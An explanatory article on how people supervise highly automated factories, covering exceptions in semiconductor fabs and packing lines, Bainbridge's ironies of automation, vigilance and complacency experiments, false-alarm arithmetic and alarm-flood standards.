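# Human supervision of highly automated factories: what research on the ironies of automation predicts

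## What people do in a highly automated factory

In a highly automated factory, machines carry out most of the production and most of its moment-to-moment control. They move material, hold temperatures, position tools and reject items that fail a check. People decide what the factory should make, watch how it runs and deal with whatever the machines cannot. Oil refineries, power stations, bottling plants and semiconductor factories all work roughly this way, though the number of people and the work they do differ a good deal. The extreme case is the *dark* or lights-out factory, which Siemens, in *Lights-out factory*, defines as a plant that runs with no human intervention on site, while people oversee it remotely and receive alerts.

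This kind of work is usually called *supervisory control*. A person sets goals, watches and intervenes while automation does the direct control. *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* (Kluge, 2014), a study of control-room work, gives the example of a blast furnace. The operator chooses the furnace's temperature, and a feedback loop supplies the energy needed to maintain it. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Monitoring fills most of an ordinary shift. Diagnosis and intervention take far less time, but they are the reason the factory still needs a person there.

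Two jobs share these functions. The *operator* watches the line or process during the shift. The *engineer* steps in when the operator cannot resolve a problem, and afterwards changes the system. In a refinery, according to Kluge, a typical shift team has a shift leader, a console operator who runs the process from screens, and two to five field operators who walk the plant, check that the sensors read correctly and respond first when something breaks. A process engineer troubleshoots the production units. A control engineer tunes the automatic controllers and often investigates a fault only once the operators have stabilised the plant. Operators can consult the engineers on weekdays, but at night fewer engineers are on site and the operators take on more of the responsibility.

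An *exception* is an event that the automation cannot properly resolve by itself, so a person has to. When an exception is *flagged*, the automation signals that it needs help. When it is *unflagged*, the automation carries on incorrectly and a person must notice the problem. *Process industries versus discrete processing* (Müller and Oehm, 2019), a review of operators' work in two kinds of industry, describes yoghurt lines that produce both. When a packaging machine runs out of cardboard, a red light flashes and a buzzer sounds. When yoghurt splashes onto the rim of a cup during filling, the next machine seals the cup anyway. The seam leaks but the cup looks normal, so only a random quality check will find the fault.

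### One exception in a semiconductor plant

A semiconductor factory, or fab, shows how an exception passes from machine to operator to engineer. The fab builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, by adding, patterning and removing layers of material. Wafers travel in groups called lots. A lot goes through several hundred steps, according to the doctoral thesis *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), which uses data from a plant in Reutlingen, Germany, and each test or repeated step adds to the count. The fab described in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) uses both automated and manual transport, so people still do some of the carrying.

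Suppose a deposition chamber, which lays a thin film on each wafer, starts laying it unevenly. An instrument measures the film after the step, and software plots the reading on a control chart, a running record with an upper and a lower limit. A reading outside these *control limits* means the process is no longer behaving as it normally does. The wafer may still meet its requirements, which are defined by separate *specification limits*. Applied Materials warns in *AI will enable next generation quality systems* that readings outside the control limits frequently move outside the specification limits if nobody acts.

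The software now responds to exceptions without waiting for anyone. The automatic responses SAP lists in *Implement FDC process control & reduce yield loss excursions and improve CPK* include an alarm, a hold on the lot and a hold on a single wafer. These responses flag the exception and stop the wafers for the moment, but the automation has no rule for deciding what has gone wrong or what to do with the wafers.

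The operator takes over and follows an out-of-control action plan, which iSixSigma's *What is an Out of Control Action Plan?* describes as a contingency plan for measurements that leave their acceptable range. An obvious early check is whether the reading is right, because a faulty instrument can trigger the same alarm as a faulty film. Measuring the wafer again or measuring its neighbours can settle that. If the deviation is real and the plan offers no remedy, the operator calls the engineer responsible for that part of the process.

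The engineer has to work out a cause from several kinds of evidence at once. *SemiFA* (2026), which presents an AI system that drafts failure reports, gives a worked example, although its equipment records are synthetic. In the example, defects cluster in the centre of the wafer. The pattern fits a temperature gradient across the deposition chamber, and an earlier lot had shown something similar. The suggested remedy is to adjust the spacing of the showerhead, the plate that spreads gas over the wafer, and to raise the temperature of the heater at the chamber's edge by 3°C. Choosing that remedy required knowledge of the chamber and the earlier lot as well as the defect pattern.

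According to Applied Materials, a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month has more than 2,500 out-of-specification events a month, or over 80 a day, and each takes 25 to 40 minutes to troubleshoot. The company uses these figures to promote software that would shorten the work, so they may well be high, but even half as many events, if each took that long, would keep roughly one person busy around the clock.

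Someone must then decide whether to rework the wafers on hold, scrap them, or release them if the engineer judges the deviation harmless. Rework here means stripping the film and laying it again. Applied Materials reports that most out-of-specification events end in scrap where rework is impossible. The Reutlingen thesis lists long waiting times, along with failed tests, as a cause of rework, so a long hold can itself make rework necessary.

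People also decide when a chamber that has stopped can return to production. In *Available Is Not In Control*, Shteinberg (2026), who has worked in high-volume fabs for over a decade, describes a chamber that drops out of production at 2 a.m. and comes back forty minutes later. The operator in the operations centre wants to use it at once because a later step is running out of wafers. The shift group leader of the engineering team wants to run test wafers before any product goes near it. They have a few minutes and partial data. Shteinberg thinks that both are right and that no written procedure settles the question. He writes from experience and offers no measurements, but his account explains why this decision so often falls to people. They have to weigh that night's output against a problem that would appear days later, if at all.

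The last step is to stop the fault from recurring. A patent, *System and method for corrective action tracking in semiconductor processing*, describes one way to do this. The fab logs each out-of-control event against its lot, groups events with common symptoms into a single issue record, and assigns the record an owner, who must make sure the cause is removed. The correction might be a new heater setting, a tighter limit on the control chart or more frequent maintenance of the chamber. Most of this account comes from vendors, a patent and one practitioner, so it describes the procedure as firms intend it, and real shifts are surely messier.

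All of this depends on the first measurement. If the film had drifted in a way that no instrument checked, the chart would have stayed within its limits and the lot would have moved on. Shteinberg calls this a "quiet excursion" and says a fab may not catch one until two hundred wafers have passed through. Because nothing triggers a hold or an action plan in such a case, someone has to notice that something looks odd.

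### Process plants and packaging lines

The difficulty of the supervisor's job depends heavily on what the factory makes. *Process manufacturing* is the continuous or batch production of materials such as fuels and chemicals. *Discrete manufacturing* is the production of separate items such as cars or ovens. Müller and Oehm compare the process industries with what they call discrete processing, the high-speed making and packing of consumer goods such as biscuits, yoghurt and chocolate. They point out that car assembly runs much more slowly and is less affected by moisture and temperature. Their findings on packing lines therefore do not apply to every discrete factory.

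Chemical plants respond slowly to changes. A large vessel takes time to heat, a plant may need hours or even days to start up, and an operator who changes a setting may not learn until much later whether it helped. On a packing line the effect is almost immediate. Changing the feed rate of a bread slicer, for example, affects the very next slice. The slower response gives control-room operators time to think, but it also makes it risky to wait for a problem to appear before acting. Good operators therefore work ahead of the process. For example, they read the pressure on either side of a filter to estimate when it will need cleaning, instead of waiting for an alarm when it clogs.

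Chemical plants and packing lines differ just as much in what operators can see. Chemicals react inside closed vessels, so control room operators have only sensor readings to go on, and some quantities, such as the exact composition of the product, have no affordable sensor. In an example from Müller and Oehm, a field operator can see wax building up on a valve, but control room operators learn of it only when the valve stops working properly. On a packing line, workers can usually see faults, such as trays falling on the floor, except for those like the leaking yoghurt seam or those on items that pass too fast for the eye.

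Operators in continuous plants intervene five or six times an hour, for one to four minutes at a time, according to a 1993 source that Müller and Oehm cite. Most of these interventions are routine adjustments, not responses to faults. They also cite a study of dairy packaging lines that found a fault every 4.5 minutes on average early in the machines' life. Most such faults take less than two minutes to clear. But a juice-bottling plant with machines in the middle years of their life went 748 minutes between faults, longer than an eight-hour shift. A packing line that is past its early faults may therefore give its operator as little to do as a refinery does.

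The last difference is that a packing line can stop at almost any moment, while most chemical processes continue whether or not anyone acts. When a packing line stops, the operator clears the spoiled items and restarts it, and part-finished goods stored between machines keep the rest of the plant running for a while. In a chemical process, a mistake can ruin everything in a vessel because all of it is under the same conditions. Job designers need to consider how far a factory can protect its supervisors by letting them stop production.

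In one case from the review, a pump in a process plant makes an odd noise. One possible cause is cavitation, in which the pressure of a liquid falls so low that bubbles form and then collapse against the pump. To test for this, the operators must raise the pressure enough to stop bubbles from forming, and they have at least three ways to do it. They can fill the vessel upstream if it has room, slow the pump, which slows production, or change the mixture, which may spoil the product. To choose, they must understand the physics and know the current state of the plant and which loss matters least that day.

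In the other case, trays of yoghurt keep dropping off a conveyor belt. The operators stop the line, clean up and restart, but seven minutes later it happens again. At the shift change, a colleague hears about the problem and wipes the belt with a wet sponge. The fault does not return during his shift. An analysis later found that dust from the cardboard trays had made the belt slippery, so the trays did not turn far enough and tipped over. No designer would have thought to fit a sensor for cardboard dust, but the colleague knew the remedy because he had seen the fault before.

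Training differs in the same way. In Germany a process operator typically completes a three-year vocational course, and field operators say it takes about five years to understand a whole plant. Many packing-line workers get only a brief introduction to the machine. Müller and Oehm argue that packing lines still need skill, because poorly qualified operators reduce output and waste material. They also note that control-room staff actively search for information and interpret it, whereas a worker picking broken biscuits off a belt for eight hours simply scans. Their account of process plants rests on a large research literature. They found little to review on packing lines, so they relied on informal observation and talks with experts, and called the result "somewhat speculative". The broad contrast is still believable, because most of it follows from the physics of the two kinds of production.

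A fab has features of both a packing line and a process plant. Its wafers are separate objects, so a person can put a lot on hold, at least for a time, as on a packing line. But the faults are mostly invisible, come from chemistry inside closed chambers, and may show up many steps after their cause, so the engineer needs the understanding of a process operator.

### Frequent, rare and unprecedented exceptions

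Exceptions also differ in how often they occur and whether anyone has met them before, and Kluge sorts control room situations on this basis. *Routine* situations recur often and follow a known course. *Non-routine but normal* situations are infrequent but have a written procedure. Examples are starting up a refinery after an overhaul and an automation malfunction that sends operators back to a procedure they have not used for years. In *abnormal* situations, normal procedures are not enough because events combine in a way that nobody planned for. Müller and Oehm note that severe accidents in process plants typically arise this way, from several faults that would each be trivial alone.

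The same event can belong to different classes in different factories. Batch plants start up often, so a start-up is close to routine for their operators, while a refinery crew may go years without one. People also don't always understand the events they deal with often. The yoghurt trays fell every few minutes, but most of the people picking them up did not know why.

Frequent exceptions at least give people practice. A person who clears dozens of stoppages in a shift stays alert to them, keeps the skill and knows the state of the machine. Rare exceptions don't provide this practice, even when a procedure exists for them, and people must also notice the unflagged ones themselves. Kluge cites an estimate that the petrochemical industry loses 3 to 8 per cent of its capacity, or about $10 billion a year, to non-routine situations. Research on the ironies of automation, which began with the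 psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, is mainly about these rare and unflagged exceptions, and frequent faults are most useful to it as a comparison. Engineers tend to increase the proportion of rare exceptions, because each time they remove the cause of a recurring fault, operators lose a problem they knew how to handle. The remaining exceptions are more often ones that nobody on the shift has dealt with recently, or ever.

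## Bainbridge's argument that automation makes the operator's job harder

Bainbridge (1983), who had studied how process operators think, made a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* about the rare exceptions that remain when engineers remove the recurring ones. By an *irony* she meant circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. Designers expect a machine that takes over people's work to remove their chances of making errors. An *irony of automation* is an effect contrary to that expectation.

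Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries and borrowed some examples from aircraft cockpits. She did not number her steps, but they come down to six premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The rest consists of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. People cannot watch effectively for events that almost never happen.
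4. Manual and diagnostic skills fade when people do not use them.
5. A person who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it.
6. Nobody can check, in real time, a computer that decides faster and better than they do.

If Bainbridge's premises hold, automation weakens operators' skills and then calls on them when something is wrong with the process. They then have more to do, just when they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Her 1983 paper had direct experimental evidence only for the premise about watching. For the others, she relied on observation of operators, general knowledge about memory, and reasoning.

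### What designers leave over

Bainbridge argued that designers who try to remove the operator from the system because they regard the operator as unreliable also make mistakes, and that these mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures, and wrote that people who had collected some were reluctant to publish them because some errors get reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error began.

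Bainbridge's other point is that designers automate what they can specify, so the operator inherits an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. Working out why a semiconductor lot is on hold is one such task. This part of the argument does not need figures because it is close to true by definition, as an exception is a case the automation does not handle.

### Watching, skill and the current picture

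Bainbridge based her claim that people are poor at monitoring on vigilance experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published around 1950. She concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Researchers call this decline in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*. She argued that an automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone must notice when the alarm system itself fails. Keeping a written log does not help much, she added, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

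Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for a drifting variable, so the trend becomes visible only when the control can no longer compensate. Mackworth's evidence came from laboratory tasks, and Bainbridge extended it to control rooms by inference. She also went too far in calling such monitoring "humanly impossible", because a person who detects fewer faults as time passes still detects some.

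Her evidence on manual skill was less direct. Several studies had compared experienced and inexperienced process operators as they moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while with inexperienced operators it swung above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that people lose this skill without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so a formerly experienced operator who now only monitors may have become an inexperienced one. When the process swings, such operators struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own action. She cited no evidence, however, that experienced operators lose the skill when they stop using it.

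Diagnosis requires knowledge of the process. Bainbridge drew on the psychology of memory to argue that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and gave the example of a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and then ignored. People also acquire this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing whether it worked. Supervisors and engineers whom the operator calls for help cannot take over either if they have not been using the relevant knowledge.

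Skilled operators also keep in mind what the process is doing now. According to Bainbridge, who had researched this earlier, they remember the predictions and decisions they have made about the process rather than the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Operators who must respond quickly to an alarm don't have that time and must act on very little information. Later researchers call this condition being *out of the loop*.

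Experimental support for this premise already existed, although Bainbridge did not cite it. *Ironies of Automation* (Strauch, 2018), a review named after her paper, describes an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation.

Some results she did cite point the other way. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but a complex cockpit simulator better with an autopilot. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but in more depth when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore help people understand a situation when they would otherwise be too busy to think about it.

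### Checking a computer that decides better

Even an alert and well-practised operator cannot reliably check the computer's decisions. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more variables and apply its criteria more precisely. The operator therefore cannot confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the plant uses the computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the operator has no good grounds for choosing between their own answer and the computer's when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that designers had set the operator an impossible task.

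She argued for this by logic alone, and the last step holds only if judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. Often it takes less, because a person can judge a decision by its effects if someone can say beforehand what a good effect is and can observe it in time. An operator in a semiconductor plant can see from a measurement that a film is too thick without knowing how the controller chose the deposition time. Bainbridge recommended this kind of check for computers that catch human errors, because checking the effects of an action requires no assumption about how the person meant to achieve them. Her advice works equally well when a person checks a computer.

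Checking effects fails when they appear too late or when the correct value keeps changing. In a batch process, a temperature that is right in the first hour may be wrong in the second, so the operator has to know how the temperature should change throughout the batch. A screen could display this, but Bainbridge pointed out that a computer that can generate the correct values can also compare them with the actual ones. She added that the operator would still have to wonder whether the computer was working properly.

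An operator can also reject a decision that breaks a known limit, such as a pressure higher than a vessel can bear, but this catches little besides gross errors. When software chooses which lot a machine should process next, for example, almost any choice is permissible. The plant bought the software to find the best choice, but the operator cannot tell whether it did, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

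With enough time, a person may be able to retrace how the computer reached its decision. Bainbridge held that if operators must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. The plant then loses some of the benefit of automating. She also mentions a talk in which Ephrath described a system that performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. One talk is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

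How hard the operator's job becomes also depends on why the firm installed the computer. If the firm wanted speed or lower costs, an operator with time to think may judge a single decision as well as the computer does. The full difficulty arises only when the computer's judgement is better than the operator's.

Even then, a less accurate judge can be useful. Suppose a computer chooses between two options a thousand times and gets 20 wrong, while an operator judging the same cases gets 100 wrong, and their errors are independent. They will both be wrong in about 2 cases and disagree in about 116, and the computer will be right in about 98 of those. If the operator overrode the computer at every disagreement, errors would rise from 20 to 100, and if the operator always deferred, they would stay at 20. But if the plant can hold the disputed decisions until someone finds the right answer, only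 the 2 shared errors remain.

The monitoring task Bainbridge describes is impossible if the operator has to choose on the spot between their own judgment and the computer's, but manageable if work can stop when the two disagree. It also helps if the operator's errors have different causes from the computer's, which is most likely when the operator has seen something that no sensor measures, such as cardboard dust on a conveyor belt.

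### Why the most reliable plants may need the most training

Bainbridge also thought frequent alarms gave operators practice. More reliable automation raises fewer alarms, so the firm has to provide that practice in other ways, such as on simulators. She therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

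Training is limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault and written procedures cannot cover every possibility. Firms expect operators to handle whatever the procedures leave out, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

The loss of skill may go unnoticed for years, because a plant's first supervisors are often former manual operators who learned the process by controlling it. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the plants of her day depended on these people's skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. If she was right, a good safety record in a plant's early years is weak evidence of how well its later supervisors will cope. She had no data on this, and testing it would require comparing supervisors who once ran the process by hand with others who never did.

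Operators may value practice at manual control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She thought that skill gives people confidence that they can take over, and that without it the job is very boring but carries great responsibility. However, a preliminary study she cites linked low stress and good health to a process that was easy to control, whether people or adequate automation controlled it.

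### Reception and objections

By November 2016, according to Strauch, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper. That was more than three times the number for Wiener and Curry's 1980 article on cockpit automation, which had raised several of the same concerns. In *The ironies of automation*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found that the ironies persisted although technology had become faster and more reliable.

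Strauch, who worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board, tested Bainbridge's predictions against accidents, some of which he had helped to investigate. On one cruise ship, the captain and staff captain gave the automatic navigation system the wrong sea state. The ship began to wander off course, and they allowed it larger rudder movements to silence the alarms. Then they left the second mate in charge. He did not know about the settings, so when the turns grew worse he switched to manual steering, and his corrections made the ship swing further. It heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had described much the same sequence, in which an operator takes over without knowing the current state of the process, makes it oscillate, and cannot tell whether the fault is his or the system's.

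The case most similar to a factory is a 2010 oil pipeline rupture in Michigan. For more than 17 hours, operators in a distant control room thought a harmless gap in the flow of oil was causing the alarms, and they restarted the pumps twice. The supervisors they called in made the same mistake.

These accidents show that the failures she described occur. They don't show how common these failures are, because Strauch chose cases that fit and had no count of the faults that operators caught. Most of his cases come from aviation. He concluded that the ironies remain unresolved, but acknowledged that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power stations had become less frequent.

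Automation can make the operator's job harder and still reduce losses. Losses from exceptions depend on how many occur, what share of them people mishandle and how severe each mistake is. If automation cuts the number of exceptions to a tenth and doubles the share that people mishandle, the operator's job is harder, but the number of mishandled exceptions falls to a fifth. Bainbridge's premises are about the difficulty of the job and do not imply that automated plants are less safe overall.

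Researchers still disagree about how much weight the overall record should carry. De Winter and Eisma (2024) cited Tesla as a company that had ignored research on the harmful effects of automation without a clear rise in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a reply, objects that this overlooks recalls by the US road-safety regulator. Recalls are evidence of defects, but they do not establish whether fatal accidents rose or fell.

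Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticise a more basic habit, treating human variability as a fault. Human factors engineering, the field that fits work and machines to people, has compared people with machines since the psychologist Paul Fitts did so in 1951. People look slow and inconsistent in that comparison, and the field uses training, procedures, design and automation to make them less so. Hollnagel and Dekker regard variability as indispensable because work never goes quite as its designers imagined and people have to adapt. In their example, anaesthetists received a new monitoring system for heart operations, and staff had to relabel and rearrange the display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

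Bainbridge would have agreed with much of this, since she too traced the trouble to designers who want to eliminate an unreliable operator. Hollnagel and Dekker say that she did not explicitly address the *substitution principle*, the assumption that new technology has only its intended effects on the work around it. But her whole argument contradicts that assumption.

Hollnagel and Dekker's objection weakens Bainbridge's picture of an operator who mostly sits and waits. If operators constantly adapt the plan to actual conditions in the plant, they keep some of their skill and some knowledge of the plant's current state. The operators in continuous plants who intervene five or six times an hour may be an example. But Hollnagel and Dekker do not measure how much operators still adapt as automation increases, and small routine adjustments may not exercise the skills that a rare failure demands.

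### Conditions under which the argument fails

Bainbridge recognized several limits to her argument. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down and nobody has to take over. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. Some failures develop within seconds and without warning, so even an operator already controlling the process by hand could not respond. Only automatic protection can deal with those, and if it is not possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the plant. Takeover is therefore hardest between these extremes, when a process is difficult or expensive to stop and a failure develops faster than an operator can work out what is happening. Packing lines mostly avoid this problem because they can stop at almost any moment, but refineries often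 do not.

Experiments and field studies can test the other conditions. The argument loses force if people can keep detecting rare faults for hours, for instance because the faults stand out. It also loses force if skills outlast the usual gap between exceptions, or if people who have been monitoring take over about as well as people who have been in control. The premise about checking depends on whether the effects of a computer's decision become visible while someone can still reverse it.

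Disproving one premise would not refute Bainbridge's argument, because each describes a separate obstacle for the operator. A perfectly skilled operator still has to notice the fault, and an operator who notices it at once may not know how to correct it. A plant that flagged every exception and then stopped safely would avoid most of these obstacles, but it is harder to design a plant to handle exceptions it doesn't flag.

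## Noticing a rare fault: attention, over-trust and alarms

Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can diagnose or correct it. If the automation flags the fault, a person has to pick that alarm out from any others. If it doesn't, a person has to spot the fault on a screen, on the line or in the product. Bainbridge based her claim that people are bad at spotting unflagged faults on wartime radar research, but the results of that research are less bleak than her summary of them.

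### How detection falls during a watch

During the Second World War the Royal Air Force found that radar operators on long patrols missed targets, and it asked Mackworth to find out why. Instead of a radar screen, he used a plain dial with a pointer that moved round in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Each volunteer watched alone for two hours and pressed a key on seeing a double jump. The double jumps came 12 times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals.

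Mackworth's volunteers caught roughly 85 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 75 per cent in the second and a little over 70 per cent in the last. He found this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, with sounds as well as sights.

Bainbridge's word "impossible" overstates the loss in these figures, and most of that loss occurred within the first hour. But the volunteers missed more than a quarter of the signals, though they knew signals were coming and had nothing else to do. A plant that must catch nearly every fault cannot rely on one person watching a screen, whatever the length of the shift.

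Researchers often analyse the decline with *signal detection theory*, which separates two reasons for missing a signal. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from the background, which is a loss of *sensitivity*, or may want more evidence before reporting anything, which is a change of *criterion*. For example, a watcher might report 85 per cent of signals and wrongly report 5 per cent of ordinary events. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for signals and ordinary events, sensitivity is d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.05), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. This gives 1.04 + 1.64, or about 2.68. If the watcher then grows more cautious and wrongly reports only 2 per cent of ordinary events, with d′ still at 2.68, the share of signals reported falls to 73 per cent.

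The numbers in this example are invented, but the fall is about as large as the one Mackworth measured. The watcher still sees as well as before. The cause of a fall matters to a factory because the remedies differ. An operator who has become cautious may report more if mistaken reports carry no penalty, while one who has lost sensitivity needs a rest or a clearer signal. Experimenters have found both kinds of decline. Sensitivity falls mostly when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory.

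Other conditions change the size of the decrement. People do worse when signals are faint, brief or rare, and when they can't predict where a signal will appear. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call in the middle of the watch restored detection for a while, and alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented most of the decline. These findings suggest rotating control-room staff between watching and other work, and displaying the correct value beside the measured one so that nobody has to remember it. Bainbridge recommended such displays, though she doubted that operators would look at them if the computer almost never failed.

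How far these findings apply to a real control room is debatable. Mackworth's double jump lasted a moment and left no trace, whereas many process faults stay on the screen until someone acts. If an operator has a 75 per cent chance of spotting such a fault at each look, and the looks are independent, the operator will miss it in three looks only once in 64 cases. The looks probably aren't independent, because a person who has accepted a reading once tends to accept it again. As Müller and Oehm observed, control-room staff also search for information and interpret it as well as watching dials, and that search breaks up the monotony.

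Other differences suggest that the laboratory figures overstate how well operators would detect faults in a factory. Mackworth's volunteers saw 24 signals an hour, while a control-room operator may wait months for a particular fault, and rarer signals are harder to detect. Researchers have since measured a decrement in tasks closer to industrial work, including process control, semi-automated train driving and the detection of computer intrusions. The decrement therefore probably occurs in factories too, but Mackworth's percentages should not be applied to control rooms, because they describe one display and one kind of signal.

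### Checking automation that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who had no machine helping them, a factory operator watches a process that automation is already monitoring, and has good reason to think the automation will catch most faults. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. The idea came from aviation, where analysts of incident reports used the word for crews who assumed without justification that all was well.

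For years, complacency was mainly a label that investigators applied after the event. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people aged 19 to 43.

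Each person had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and supervise software that monitored four gauges, all at the same time. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge drifted off centre. If the software caught the drift, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, as with an unflagged exception in a factory, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

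For half of the people, the software's reliability never changed. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The researchers expected people with consistent software to make up their minds about it early and stop questioning it.

Both groups had detected gauge faults well when they practised by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block with the software. In each of the remaining 11 blocks, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults the software missed. Its detection rate rose above 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate of the group with constant reliability stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the groups clearly diverged at about 20 minutes.

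Parasuraman and colleagues then switched the software off without warning for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with software of constant reliability improved but did not reach the level of the others. This is the clearest evidence of complacency in the experiment, because neglecting the gauges made no sense once the software was catching nothing. A low detection rate while the software was running might only reflect a sensible decision to rely on software that mostly worked.

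The higher detection rate could more than make up for weaker software. Software that alternates between the two levels catches about 72 per cent of faults on average, and a person who notices 80 per cent of the remainder brings the total to about 94 per cent. With software that always catches 87.5 per cent, the person would have to notice 55 per cent of its misses to reach the same total. This is not a reason to make a plant's automation fail more often, since Bainbridge had already warned that operators who face artificially frequent failures will stop trusting the system.

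The second experiment took away the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to supervise, people detected the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this research therefore depends largely on where people direct their attention when several tasks compete for it. The researchers probably encouraged complacency by telling people to focus on the joystick and fuel while also supervising the gauges. Managers send real operators a similar message whenever they praise them for output, answered radio calls and completed logs, none of which involves checking the automation.

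To the researchers' surprise, when reliability was constant, people whose software missed seven faults in a block did no better than those whose software missed two. The experiment had 24 people across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the result holds, more frequent failures do not by themselves keep people alert, and the consistency of the automation matters more.

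Factory automation is much more reliable than the software in these experiments. The 1992 report suggested, but did not test, that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99 to 100 per cent reliable. That suggestion seems right, since a person who sees one failure a month has even less reason to check. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, treat such over-reliance as a form of misuse, and list workload and the automation's consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

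*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review reached similar conclusions about *automation bias*, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid when its advice is wrong. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Telling operators to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much.

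### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm avoids both weaknesses. It does not tire, it can cover thousands of measurements, and the operator has to respond only when it sounds. However, if a fault is rare enough, most alarms will be false even if the alarm system is very accurate.

If a machine produces 100 faults in a million cycles, an alarm that detects 99 per cent of faults and wrongly sounds on 1 per cent of good cycles will catch 99 faults. It will also sound on 9,999 of the 999,900 good cycles. The operator will hear 10,098 alarms, of which only about 1 in 100 will be real.

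Improving the process so that faults are rarer makes this proportion worse. The table shows what happens if engineers cut faults to a tenth or reduce false alarms instead. In every row the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults.

| Faults in a million cycles | Good cycles that set off the alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1 in 100 |
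| 10 | 1 in 100 | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

A better detection rate hardly helps, because an alarm that caught all 100 faults instead of 99 would add only one real alarm. The alarm becomes believable only when false alarms are about as rare as the faults, which is hard to achieve with a single sensor.

A second check can raise the share of real alarms to about half. If the plant retests every suspect item with an equally accurate test, and the two tests make their errors independently, about 98 real faults and 100 good items still trigger an alarm. The plant misses one more fault than it would with a single test. Remeasuring a wafer before holding the lot is an example of such a check. The gain is smaller when both tests share a weakness, such as a dirty lens used for both measurements.

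The arithmetic also shows why people ignore alarms. If each cycle takes ten seconds, the million cycles take about 116 days of continuous running, and the operator hears about 87 alarms a day, or one every 16 or 17 minutes. Checking them at two minutes each takes nearly three hours a day and finds, on average, less than one real fault. An operator who silences every alarm without looking is right 99 per cent of the time, but over the 116 days lets through all 99 faults that the alarm caught.

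### How many alarms a person can handle

Even accurate alarms are little help in an *alarm flood*, when more arrive in a short time than an operator can read and act on. Most of the benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from the International Society of Automation.

For steady operation, EEMUA 191 rates an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than 10 alarms as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive. ISA-18.2 sets a similar acceptable average of about 150 alarms a day for each operator, and puts the most an operator can manage at about 300 a day. Its target is for fewer than 1 per cent of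 ten-minute periods to contain more than 10 alarms.

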